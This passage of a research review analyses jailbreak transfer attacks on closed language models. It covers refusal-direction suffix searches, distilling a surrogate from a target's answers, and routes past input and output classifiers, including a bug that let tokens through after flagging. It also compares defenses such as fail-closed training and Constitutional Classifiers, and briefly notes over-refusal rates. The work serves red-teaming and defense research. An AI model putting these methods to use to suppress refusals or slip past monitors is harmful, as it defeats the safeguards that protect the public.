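The attack may also take more than one query per request. Huang and colleagues define the best suffix as the one that works on the most training requests for a given pair of surrogate and target. To find it, an attacker would first have to try 50 suffixes on 50 requests, which takes 2,500 queries to the target. That adds few queries per request if the attacker then uses the suffix many times, but the provider could see them.

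### How much the refusal signal is worth to an attacker

To see how much work IRIS saves, it is better to compare it with an attacker who uses ordinary AutoDAN but tries all 50 suffixes on every request and succeeds if any of them works. Success rates alone don't show how much work is saved.

| Target | AutoDAN, 50 tries | IRIS, one try |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70 | 76 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 86 |
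| o3-mini | 38 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96 | 90 |

On three of the four models, one try with IRIS, which uses the surrogate's refusal direction, did better than 50 tries without IRIS.

This doesn't show that the closed models have the same refusal direction as Llama 3. The penalty may just make the search better at finding strong jailbreaks, which may transfer for other reasons. To separate these explanations, researchers could take suffixes that work equally well on the surrogate and compare how well those found with and without the penalty transfer. They could also penalize a random direction as a control.

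The results for SCAV, another attack in the same experiments, suggest that an attacker may not need the refusal direction itself, as long as some internal signal separates prompts the surrogate would refuse from those it would answer. SCAV guides AutoDAN with a classifier trained on the surrogate's activations. It succeeded on 54% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 52% for IRIS, and with 50 tries per request it matched or beat IRIS on all four models in the second table. However, the classifier may use much the same information as the refusal direction.

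The success rates also depend on the requests. Huang and colleagues took their 50 test requests from AdvBench, the same collection they had used to make the suffixes. On 200 requests from HarmBench, scored by the same judge, the success rate fell to 44% on GPT-4o and 32% on GPT-4. The closed models attacked all date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not apply to models sold in late 2026.

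### Pushing a prompt away from refusal

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured what successful suffixes do inside a model. They used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models: Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. They then tried each suffix on the same model with 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

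For each combination, they calculated how far the suffix pushes the activation away from refusal:

push = (activation along r without the suffix) − (activation along r with it)

They also measured how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to r, and how strongly the request activates r on its own. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts success from these two measures and the push. The push was the strongest predictor for every language model except Vicuna, where the request's own activation of r was a stronger one. With the other measures at their averages, raising the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen, 32 on Vicuna, 37 on Llama 2 and 3 on Llama 3.2. Similarity in meaning between two requests hardly helped to predict whether a suffix would carry over from one to the other.

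Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 often worked on Qwen, and the push again predicted which ones did. Suffixes rarely worked in the other direction, and there were too few successes to find any reliable predictor.

A likely reason for this difference is that Llama 3.2 is harder to jailbreak. The models' similarity can't explain it, because similarity is the same in both directions. In an invented example, a harmful request has an activation of 8 along the refusal direction in both models. Llama refuses whenever the activation is above 3, and Qwen whenever it is above 5. A suffix has to lower the activation by at least 5 to work on Llama but only by 3 to work on Qwen, so one that works on Llama also works on Qwen. A suffix that lowers it by 4 works on Qwen but fails on Llama.

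An attacker therefore benefits from a surrogate that is hard to jailbreak, such as Llama 3. Suffixes that Huang and colleagues made on Llama 3 with IRIS and GCG succeeded on 58% of requests to Llama 3 itself, but on 82% to 90% of requests to Vicuna and two Mistral models. By the same reasoning, a closed model should be better protected if it refuses more firmly than any open model the attacker can practice on, even if both use the same direction to refuse.

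Ball and colleagues gained much less from deliberately increasing the push than Huang and colleagues did. When they added it to GCG's objective on Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six strengths and fell below 1.4% at the two highest. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because Ball and colleagues used a smaller model and tested each suffix on many requests. Still, a quantity that predicts success well isn't always a good one for a search to optimize.

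*Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte and colleagues, 2026) also raises doubts about what the refusal signal contributes. The researchers guided AutoDAN with a classifier that predicts refusal from a model's intermediate activations. One of their targets was Qwen3.6 27B, an open model from 2026. Prompts made on two smaller models with ordinary AutoDAN succeeded on 15% of requests to it. The researchers also made 16 sets of prompts with the classifier reading different layers of the smaller models. These sets succeeded on between 7% and 38% of requests, and nine did better than ordinary AutoDAN. Seven of the nine came from the smaller Qwen model and two from Llama 3.2 3B, as one would expect if refusal signals carry over best between related models.

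Collu and colleagues then reversed the search so that it favored prompts that the classifier expected the model to refuse. If the attack had depended on the refusal signal, its success rate should have dropped sharply. On the two smaller models, the rate hardly changed and stayed at about 90% or higher. AutoDAN's wording changes were apparently enough to break those models whatever the classifier predicted. Collu and colleagues report the reversed search only for attacks on the models used in the search, so the results don't show how much the classifier helped attacks transfer to other models.

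### Choosing or making a similar surrogate

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied similarity on a larger scale, using 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times, and a judge scored the answers. For each pair of models, they checked how well a prompt's average score on one predicted its success on the other.

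The measure of similarity between the two models uses 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, it compares the 100 others with the closest activations in one model to the 100 closest in the other. If the two lists share 50 prompts, they contain 150 different prompts in total, so the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. Rotating or enlarging all of a model's activations doesn't affect the measure, because each prompt keeps the same neighbors.

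When two models were very similar, an attack's success on one always predicted its success on the other well. Transfer was also strong between some dissimilar models, so low similarity does not guarantee safety. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues used only harmless prompts to measure similarity, so their measure reflects how alike the models are in general, which may or may not include how they represent refusal.

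An attacker can also train a surrogate model to be more similar to the target. Angell and colleagues collected a target model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and used distillation to train a surrogate to imitate them. To keep the surrogate refusing harmful requests, they added such requests to the training data, paired with refusals it had written before the training. They sent the target no harmful requests at this stage.

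They did this for three pairs of models from different families. The pair that changed most had Gemma 2 27B as the target and Qwen2.5 14B as the surrogate. Its similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the proportion of neighbors the two models shared rose from about 44% to 59%. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the surrogate then worked better on the target. This was true both for the fixed set of jailbreaks and for new suffixes optimized on the distilled surrogate.

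These targets were open models standing in for closed ones, so the experiment shows only that the method can work. A provider watching for harmful requests would find none during the distillation, though 52,000 queries from one customer might attract attention. Anthropic's limits on editing the conversation around recorded reasoning wouldn't prevent the distillation, since it needs only ordinary prompts and answers.

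### Whether hiding the weights still protects a model

Hiding a model's weights may still help protect it, even if it shares a refusal direction with an open model that anyone can study. A prompt prepared on the open model has to lower activation along that direction in the closed model too, and by enough to stop a refusal. It also has to get past any other protection around the closed model.

Transfers fail often enough to show that these conditions matter. Without IRIS, GCG suffixes made on Llama 3 succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-4o and on none to GPT-4. Huang and colleagues also cite Meade and colleagues, who found in 2024 that GCG suffixes don't transfer to a broad range of models. Angell and colleagues cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who found the same year that images optimized to jailbreak some vision-language models mostly failed to transfer to others.

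IRIS suffixes from Llama 3 succeeded on only 8% of requests to Llama 2, even though both models come from the same developer. Differences in safety training could explain the low rate, but so could the system prompts. Huang and colleagues gave Llama 2 a prompt with explicit safety guidelines, while Llama 3's only described it as a helpful assistant. Llama 2's prompt also blocked many harmful answers after Arditi and colleagues had edited the model's weights. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the two Mistral models also had safety instructions and still answered 90% of the requests.

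Prompts are also a weaker tool than editing the model, so an attacker limited to them would lose some of the advantage of having the weights, even with a perfect surrogate. Removing the refusal direction from Llama 3's activations produced harmful answers to 94% of requests, while the best IRIS suffixes, made with full knowledge of the same direction, did so for 58%.

A surrogate also doesn't include the filters around a closed service. An attacker can practice against the model's own refusals, but has to guess what an unseen classifier will block. Most of the experiments on transfer attacks involved no classifier that the researchers identified. The exception was OpenAI's o1 models, where Huang and colleagues ran into what was probably an input filter. They counted the results of 2,500 attempts on o1-mini:

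| Result | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the filter | 1,023 | 41% |
| Refused by the model | 939 | 38% |
| Harmful answer | 538 | 22% |

The filter blocked two in five attempts, and the model refused nearly two thirds of the rest. The filter was a second mechanism that the surrogate lacked. It was less useful against the best suffix, which got past it on 48 of the 50 AdvBench requests and succeeded on 54% of the 50. Angell and colleagues still favor external classifiers, partly because a developer can update them separately from the model.

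Hiding the weights therefore protects a model, but how much depends on how firmly the model refuses and what other safeguards surround it. It gave GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo little protection against someone with Llama 3 and a good search method. These experiments aren't enough to estimate how much it would protect a closed model from 2026 with stronger refusals and several classifiers.

### Variety between models and redundancy within one

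Companies could make transfer attacks harder by giving a closed model a refusal mechanism that differs from those in open models, or by giving it several mechanisms. In an invented example, a suffix made on an open model has a 50% chance of working on a closed model with one similar refusal mechanism. Replacing that mechanism with one unlike any in an open model might lower the chance to 10%. The developer could instead add two more mechanisms, each similar to one in an open model and able to cause refusal alone. The suffix would then have to suppress all three. If each has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, the suffix has a 12.5% chance of working (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

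The two approaches seem to protect about equally well against a single suffix, but an attacker can respond to them differently. Against an unusual mechanism, the attacker can try other surrogates. If each of ten surrogates gives an independent 10% chance of producing a suffix that works on the target, at least one suffix works about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The attacker does most of that work offline and sends the target only ten queries. Distilling the target could also produce a more similar surrogate and raise a suffix's chance of working back toward 50%.

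If a closed model relies on three familiar safety mechanisms and one open model contains all of them, the attacker can search offline for a suffix that suppresses all three, checking after each step which ones still work. The extra mechanisms then add computing time on the attacker's own hardware, but may add no queries to the target. Redundancy would help more if no open model had the same combination. Distilling the target might not reproduce that combination, because the surrogate in Angell and colleagues' experiments learned its refusals from itself rather than from the target.

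Variety among models also benefits society as a whole by limiting how many services one attack can break. IRIS suffixes from one small Llama model worked on both OpenAI and DeepSeek models. But variety may be hard to achieve. Bosco and Srinivasan's results suggest that a new architecture isn't enough, and Angell and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that even models trained on different data tend toward the same representations.

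Adding a defense to an existing model may not make it different enough to block attacks prepared on the original. Huang and colleagues took a refusal direction from Llama 3 and, without rotating it first, removed it from Llama-3-RR, the version with circuit breakers. The model then answered 94% of harmful requests. Varying the safety training might work better. Labunets found that training OLMo-2 1B on refusals with more varied openings made its refusal harder to ablate, but didn't test whether this also reduced transfer from other models.

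The experiments measure exposure to transfer attacks much better than they measure the value of redundancy, because none of them compares two targets that differ only in how many mechanisms can cause refusal. The ratio C₃/C₁ is therefore unknown for this kind of attack. A researcher could estimate it by making suffixes on Llama 3, trying them on one of Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's retrained models and on a copy with ordinary refusal training, and counting how many it takes on each before one works.

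## Prompt-only attacks on models with one or several refusal mechanisms

Someone who can only send prompts can reduce a model's activation along its refusal direction without knowing that the direction exists. Coalson and Hong compared harmful requests with versions of the same requests disguised by six jailbreaks. All six lowered activation along the direction, by up to 83%. One of the six uses prompts that people shared online in 2022 and 2023, before Arditi and colleagues published their study of the direction.

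Coalson and Hong call this kind of refusal fail-open because the model answers harmful requests once a single part fails, whereas a fail-closed model would keep refusing. They trained five open models to refuse in several ways at once and then attacked them, so their study is a fairly direct test of how much redundancy helps against prompt-only attacks.

### How wording can suppress refusal

Coalson and Hong measured how closely an activation h points along the refusal direction r by the cosine similarity:

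cos(h, r) = (r · h) / (‖r‖ ‖h‖)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The similarity is 1 if h points along r and 0 if it is at right angles to r. An 83% drop would take it from, say, 0.30 to 0.05, while directional ablation takes it to zero. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes suffix attacks such as GCG as a way to get the effect of ablation through the prompt. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports that similarity falls markedly on jailbreak prompts.

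A lower similarity doesn't prove that an attack works by suppressing refusal, because a long jailbreak prompt may lower it by adding to the activation in other directions, which increases ‖h‖ even if r · h stays the same. Restoring the lost component is a better test. Coalson and Hong ran this test on a version of Gemma 2 9B with extra refusal training, using FlipAttack, which scrambles a request and asks the model to decode it. The attack lowered activation along the refusal direction by 96% and succeeded on 82% of requests. Restoring the component while the model wrote its answer reduced success to zero, whereas adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%.

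Role-play prompts have a similar effect. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and in the same form, then put both into role-play prompts. Let r be the average difference in activations between the two groups when the requests are plain, and δ the same difference inside the role-play. They compared the two with

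ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

If ρ is 1, the difference along r is as strong as before, and if ρ is 0, none of it is left. For example, r = (4, 0) and δ = (1, 2) give ρ = 4/16 = 0.25. The difference stayed strong at the tokens of the request but weakened at the formatting tokens just before the answer. Where the two outcomes could be compared, it was weaker when the role-play overcame refusal than when it failed. The activations therefore still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but this information had less influence on the answer. Reversing some of the changes just before the answer restored refusal, so the changes helped cause the loss of refusal.

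Chowdhury and colleagues also tested every combination of the persona, the fictional scenario and the closing instructions. An element that did little alone could matter much more alongside the others, so an attacker who tests one element at a time may discard one that would have worked in combination.

### Training a model to refuse in several ways

Fail-closed training proceeds in rounds. Coalson and Hong first find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the optimization method of Wollschläger and colleagues, and add it to a list. They then retrain the model to refuse harmful requests while a projection removes every direction on the list, at every layer and token. The model has to learn another way to refuse, and the next round searches for a direction that controls refusal in the retrained model. In round k, training minimizes

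loss = −log p(refusal | harmful prompt, with r₁ … r_k removed) + λ × KL

The first term is high when the model gives refusals a low probability after the listed directions are removed. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts have moved from those of the original model, with no directions removed. The KL term discourages the model from refusing everything. When Coalson and Hong set this term's weight, λ, to zero on Gemma 2 2B, the model answered only 41% of harmless test prompts. They used λ = 1 in the main experiments.

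They ran ten rounds on 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless prompts, and kept the version of each model that best resisted attacks on 50 other harmful prompts. They also trained a variant with only the newest direction removed in each round. This variant can reuse an earlier direction, so training puts less pressure on it to develop a backup.

### Results for six attacks

Four of the six attacks (PAIR, HumanJailbreaks, PAP and FlipAttack) need only text, while GCG and AutoDAN need more. In PAIR, a second language model keeps revising the prompt in response to the target's answers. HumanJailbreaks is a collection of prompts from online communities, and PAP rewrites a request using persuasion techniques.

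The five models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged across these models.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Original models | Fail-closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradients | 44.2 | 1.7 |
| AutoDAN | Probabilities | 38.5 | 0.4 |
| PAIR | Text | 23.9 | 2.3 |
| HumanJailbreaks | Text | 20.2 | 0.3 |
| PAP | Text | 4.2 | 0.2 |
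| FlipAttack | Text | 39.4 | 5.0 |

The four text-only attacks succeeded on 22% of requests to the original models and 2% of requests to the fail-closed ones. On Llama 3 8B, PAIR's success rate fell from 18.5% (37 of 200 requests) to 1.5% (3 of 200). The clearest failure was FlipAttack on Gemma 2 9B, which still succeeded on 21.5% of requests, down from 82%. That combination accounts for nearly half of the fail-closed models' overall success rate. Coalson and Hong suggest that a larger model may be better at decoding scrambled text, but their Qwen model, which is larger still, answered only 3% of the same requests.

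These rates probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Coalson and Hong ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR separately against each retrained model, but didn't adapt the other three attacks to the defense. None of the six is designed to suppress several refusal directions at once. An attacker who can send only text can't target each direction individually, but could practice on an open model trained the same way.

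### Testing the redundancy

Coalson and Hong tested the fail-closed version of Llama 3 8B for functional redundancy. Adding any one of three learned directions made the model decline more than 90% of harmless prompts. When they removed all ten directions together, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose only from 0% to 1%. In the variant trained with one direction removed at a time, that share rose from 0% to 97% in the same test. Several of the variant's directions could also cause refusal when added, but they were not functionally redundant.

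The 1% figure somewhat understates the model's vulnerability, because the model was trained to refuse with directions from that list removed. Coalson and Hong therefore searched the finished models for new directions. In Llama 3 8B, removing a single newly optimized direction got harmful answers to 17% of requests. Across four models and two ways of finding a direction, the average was 2.5%, compared with about 75% for the original models. They didn't remove several new directions together, as a patient attacker with the weights might. Deleting enough neurons to get harmful answers to 85% of requests reduced the fail-closed models' general accuracy by about 19%, compared with less than 8% for three of the four original models.

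Jailbreak prompts weakened the learned directions unequally. On Llama 3 8B, GCG reduced activation along each of the first five directions by 10% to 15%. AutoDAN and PAIR reduced it by 53% to 58% along the first two, but by only 25% to 45% along the other three. Refusal could survive because some directions stayed active. But activation fell along all five, so they don't fail independently. The last five directions showed almost no activation on any prompts. Coalson and Hong think the later rounds may have produced mechanisms that a single direction can't describe.

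Redundant directions gave uneven protection against prefilling. The attack's average success rate over the five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was at most 5.5% on both Gemma models and on Qwen, but between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama 3 8B, the model that best resisted the six prompt attacks. Llama's refusal mechanisms may all act mainly on how an answer begins. If so, they share a weakness that removing directions doesn't reveal.

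Coalson and Hong report no fine-tuning attack, so their results don't show whether the new mechanisms would still work after a customer's training job, or after an attacker trained the model on a few hundred harmful examples using their own hardware.

### A rival without built-in redundancy

Latent adversarial training (LAT) did almost as well without deliberately creating several refusal mechanisms. During training, it searches for changes to the model's activations that cause a harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse despite them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports that a targeted version made models more resistant to jailbreaks, including PAIR, GCG and prefilling.

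In Coalson and Hong's tests, the six attacks succeeded on 2.08% of requests to LAT models and 1.64% to fail-closed ones. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The 95% confidence interval for fail-closed training's advantage runs from almost exactly zero to 0.89 percentage points, so the advantage could be large relative to such low rates, or there could be none. The calculation resamples the prompts but not the models or attacks, and success rates vary widely between attacks. PAIR succeeded on 9.3% of requests to LAT models, about four times its rate on fail-closed ones, while FlipAttack succeeded on only 0.2% of requests to LAT models.

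The scoring adds further uncertainty. In one published example, an article about the side effects of an imaginary wearable device was counted as a successful PAIR attack on LAT. Coalson and Hong used HarmBench's judge model, whose scores can depend heavily on which prompt it is shown with the answer. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025, revised 2026), Hong, Wu and colleagues had that judge score the same saved answers twice for an attack that hides requests in role descriptions. It classified 83% to 94% as harmful when given the attack prompt, but 3% to 18% when given the original request.

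The next table compares the average success of the six prompt attacks with the success of removing one direction. For each model, it shows the more effective of the two removals that Coalson and Hong tried. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Prompts, LAT | Prompts, fail-closed | Removal, original | Removal, LAT | Removal, fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 1.0 | 66.5 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
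| Llama 3 8B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 93.0 | 51.5 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.3 | 1.1 | 93.0 | 56.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.2 | 4.6 | 60.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.6 | 1.1 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The LAT versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B still depended heavily on one direction, since removing it produced harmful answers to more than half the requests. But the prompts succeeded on only 2% to 3%, perhaps because they couldn't suppress the direction enough. A single point of failure can therefore be a serious weakness when an attacker can edit the model's activations but a minor one when the attacker can only use prompts. On the fail-closed versions of these two models, the prompts' success rate was lower still, by a factor of three to four.

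Latent adversarial training (LAT) may even concentrate refusal in fewer directions. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025), two perpendicular directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless activations in Llama 2 7B after LAT, up from 54%. When Abbas and colleagues removed each model's refusal direction, the LAT version refused 17% of harmful requests and the original 20%, a difference that could be due to chance. Coalson and Hong's LAT version of the same model resisted removal of its refusal direction much better. The two groups used different forms of LAT, and Abbas and colleagues counted refusals instead of harmful answers.

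Fail-closed training needs about two forward and two backward passes per update, compared with 11 of each for LAT. Its models also answered more of the harmless test prompts, 88.5% on average compared with 77.6% for the LAT models. The LAT version of Llama 2 7B answered only 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful requests, so some of its resistance may come from refusing too much. The comparison somewhat favors the fail-closed models because their training included other prompts from XSTest.

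A defense that concentrates on one direction can also block more attacks than fail-closed training. DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training. On Granite 4.1 8B, an IBM model from 2026, it reduced average attack success from 46.0% to 0.7%, compared with 1.9% for fail-closed training. But the DeepRefusal model answered only 38% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while the fail-closed model answered all of them.

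### What redundancy adds to the number of attempts

The best control for redundancy is the variant that removes one direction at a time, because it gets the same kind of refusal training but can reuse earlier directions. Coalson and Hong compared it with full fail-closed training on Gemma 2 2B, using GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and HumanJailbreaks. The attacks succeeded one fifth as often after full training as they did against the variant. Their success rate after full training was between 1% and 2%, so the rate against the variant was probably around 6% to 8%, down from 55% for the original model. Most of the improvement in percentage points therefore didn't require redundancy.

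A fivefold difference in success rate could still matter to an attacker. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the redundant model would take about five times as many attempts, making C₃/C₁ about 5. This estimate is rough because it comes from one small model and two of the four attacks use information that a text-only attacker lacks. The success rate is also measured across many requests, so it may differ from the chance that another attempt at the same request will work.

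Best-of-N is a more direct test of repeated attempts. The attacker sends versions of a request with small random changes until one succeeds or the attempts reach a set limit. The table gives the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded within 1,200 and 7,200 attempts.

| Training | Llama 2 7B, 1,200 | Llama 2 7B, 7,200 | Gemma 2 2B, 1,200 | Gemma 2 2B, 7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4 | 98.0 | 73.9 | 82.0 |
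| Extra refusal training | 40.7 | 58.0 | 7.8 | 12.0 |
| LAT | 9.6 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Fail-closed | 8.4 | 14.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |

Against the original Llama 2 model, the attack succeeded on half the requests in fewer than 1,200 attempts. With extra refusal training, it needed between 1,200 and 2,400. Against the fail-closed model, it still hadn't succeeded on half after 7,200 attempts, at least three times as many as with extra refusal training. On Gemma, the two kinds of training gave the same final result, so the advantage of fail-closed training over extra refusal training seems to depend on the model.

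Small differences in this table may not mean much. All the final rates are even percentages, which suggests that Coalson and Hong used about 50 requests per model. If so, the gap between 14% and 20% on Llama 2 is a difference of three requests.

### When several mechanisms miss the same harm

Several refusal mechanisms can fail together if they all depend on an earlier step that detects harm. Coalson and Hong describe the PAIR prompts that beat their models this way, as disguising the harmful purpose so that it went undetected. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) supports the view that detecting harm and refusing are distinct. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal even though the model's activations still marked the request as harmful, while persuasive rewording sometimes changed the harm signal too.

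In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the refusal and harm signals at a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Persona prompts weakened the refusal signal and left the harm signal strong. PAIR weakened the harm signal and left the refusal signal strong. CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, weakened both. The PAIR result seems to conflict with Coalson and Hong's finding that PAIR suppresses the refusal direction, but Coalson and Hong averaged over all layers and used a different method to find that direction.

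Fail-closed training had its largest lead over LAT against PAIR. This is surprising if PAIR works mainly by hiding the harm, because extra refusal mechanisms that depend on the same harm signal shouldn't stop it. Coalson and Hong suggest that learning more refusal features may widen the range of content a model treats as harmful. They didn't test this, and a wider range could also make a model refuse harmless fiction.

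Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, connects a model's existing harm and refusal signals instead of adding new ones. It trains the model so that harmful content activates both the harm direction and the refusal direction, in the prompt and in the first 32 tokens of the answer. Including the answer matters because the harm signal often returned once the model had begun to write a harmful answer. Four text-only attacks succeeded on 43.0% of requests to the original Llama 3.1 8B and on 9.2% after HARC. Ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced the rate to 15.7%, but the model then refused 24% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 3.5% for HARC.

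HARC lowered CodeAttack's success rate only from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues explain that HARC strengthens two signals that are already present, and CodeAttack leaves little of either. They also found that someone with the weights could undo HARC by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. They didn't test attacks designed to beat it.

### Open and closed models under the same prompts

Hong and colleagues ran the same 16 text-only attacks on closed and open models, using 100 harmful requests. The six closed models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The five open models were smaller and included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. No model in either group had an added defense. The comparison may not show how much hiding the weights helps against prompt attacks.

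| Percentage of requests | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer without an attack | 10.3 | 36.0 |
| Harmful answer under attack | 26.5 | 36.8 |
| Safe without the attack, harmful with it | 20.4 | 21.2 |
| Harmful without the attack, safe with it | 4.2 | 20.3 |

The rows are arithmetically consistent. For the closed models, 10.3 + 20.4 − 4.2 = 26.5. The open models had a higher success rate under attack, but attacks added almost the same amount of new harm in both groups. The 0.8-point difference has a confidence interval from −2.8 to 1.3, so it could easily be due to chance.

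A low attack success rate can reflect a model's lack of ability instead of a strong refusal mechanism. Many attacks encode or scramble a request, and a small model that would have answered the plain version may fail to decode the disguised one. Ministral 8B gave harmful answers to 55% of the plain requests but only 25% of the disguised ones. The last row therefore doesn't mean that attacks made the open models safer.

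Attacks added new harm at similar rates on the closed and open models, but an attack can add harm only where the model's first answer was safe. The first answer was safe for about 90% of requests to the closed models and 64% of requests to the open ones. Dividing the rates of new harm by these shares shows that attacks turned roughly 23% of safe answers into harmful ones on the closed models and 33% on the open ones.

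The models in the two groups also differ in size, safety training and the way providers serve them, so Hong and colleagues don't attribute the differences in results to access. The closed group includes DeepSeek V3, whose weights are public. Rates of new harm in that group ranged from 5% for GPT-5.2 to 37% for DeepSeek V3, the lowest and highest in the study, so the group averages are weak evidence about the effect of hiding the weights.

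Another, simpler reason not to attribute the results to access is that the same prompt has the same effect on a model whether or not its weights are public. Access changes which prompts an attacker can prepare, but holding the prompts fixed removes that advantage from the comparison. On the open models, Hong and colleagues also ran four attacks that use the weights to help write the prompt. These succeeded on 42% of requests on average, only slightly more than the 37% for the text-only attacks. On Qwen3 8B they did worse than the text-only attacks, at 31% against 44%.

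## Classifiers and monitoring around a closed model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can run a classifier on each prompt and answer, or a probe (a small classifier that works on the model's activations), and block any exchange that scores too high. It can also look for suspicious patterns across many queries, ban accounts, and limit its most dangerous capabilities to approved customers. Users can't remove these safeguards, but someone who runs downloaded weights can leave them all out.

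Classifiers and monitoring can still stop a harmful answer after a prompt has suppressed every refusal mechanism inside the model. How much work they add for the attacker depends on whether one prompt can get past all of them.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). To train them, the researchers first wrote a "constitution" that lists kinds of content to allow and kinds to block. For chemical weapons, it allows explaining high-school chemistry and blocks purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, added known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new ones. They also included ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms. If a new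 threat appears, they can revise the constitution and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier updates a score after every token that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. The output classifier can therefore stop an answer that has already begun, unlike refusal mechanisms that act only on the first few tokens.

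Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on jailbreaks aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons, including thousands that used techniques absent from the training data. Of these jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it had only its refusal training, and fewer than 5% succeeded when the classifiers were added. The researchers had kept only prompts that worked on a model without refusal training, so the 86% doesn't describe jailbreaks in general.

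The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal increase is a rough estimate because it amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

### What human attackers found

The best-known red-teaming results come from a different system, an early prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on nearly every question in a field. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine showed it answering more than six. Sharma and colleagues measured resistance to thousands of hours of attack and a low refusal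 rate on ordinary traffic in different systems, so these results don't show that one system can achieve both.

Universal jailbreaks matter because a dangerous project takes many steps. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting each of ten answers, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). A universal jailbreak removes that protection, because an attacker who succeeds on one question can expect to succeed on the others.

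One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it exploited a bug that let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A safeguard outside the model can therefore fail through ordinary software errors even when the classifier works.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a later bounty program in which participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of the classifiers. Within seven days, four of them had obtained harmful answers to all eight target questions, and one of the four had a fully universal jailbreak.

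### A cheaper generation with a probe

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic found that attackers could beat the older system by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model answer in disguised language. The older output classifier received only the answer, so it could miss disguised content that made sense only alongside the prompt. The next-generation system uses an "exchange classifier" that scores the prompt and answer together.

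To avoid running a large classifier on everything, the researchers put a probe in front of it. For each token, the probe computes

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the activations from every layer joined into one long vector, w is a vector of the same length learned in training, b is a constant, and σ turns the score into a probability. The dot product w · a plays the same role as r · h did for the refusal direction. The model has already computed a, so the probe adds almost no computation. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model that Cunningham and colleagues use as an example, a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

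Anthropic's probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then averages the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. The table compares this system with three earlier designs. A serious jailbreak here is one that got the model to answer at least six of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

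| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
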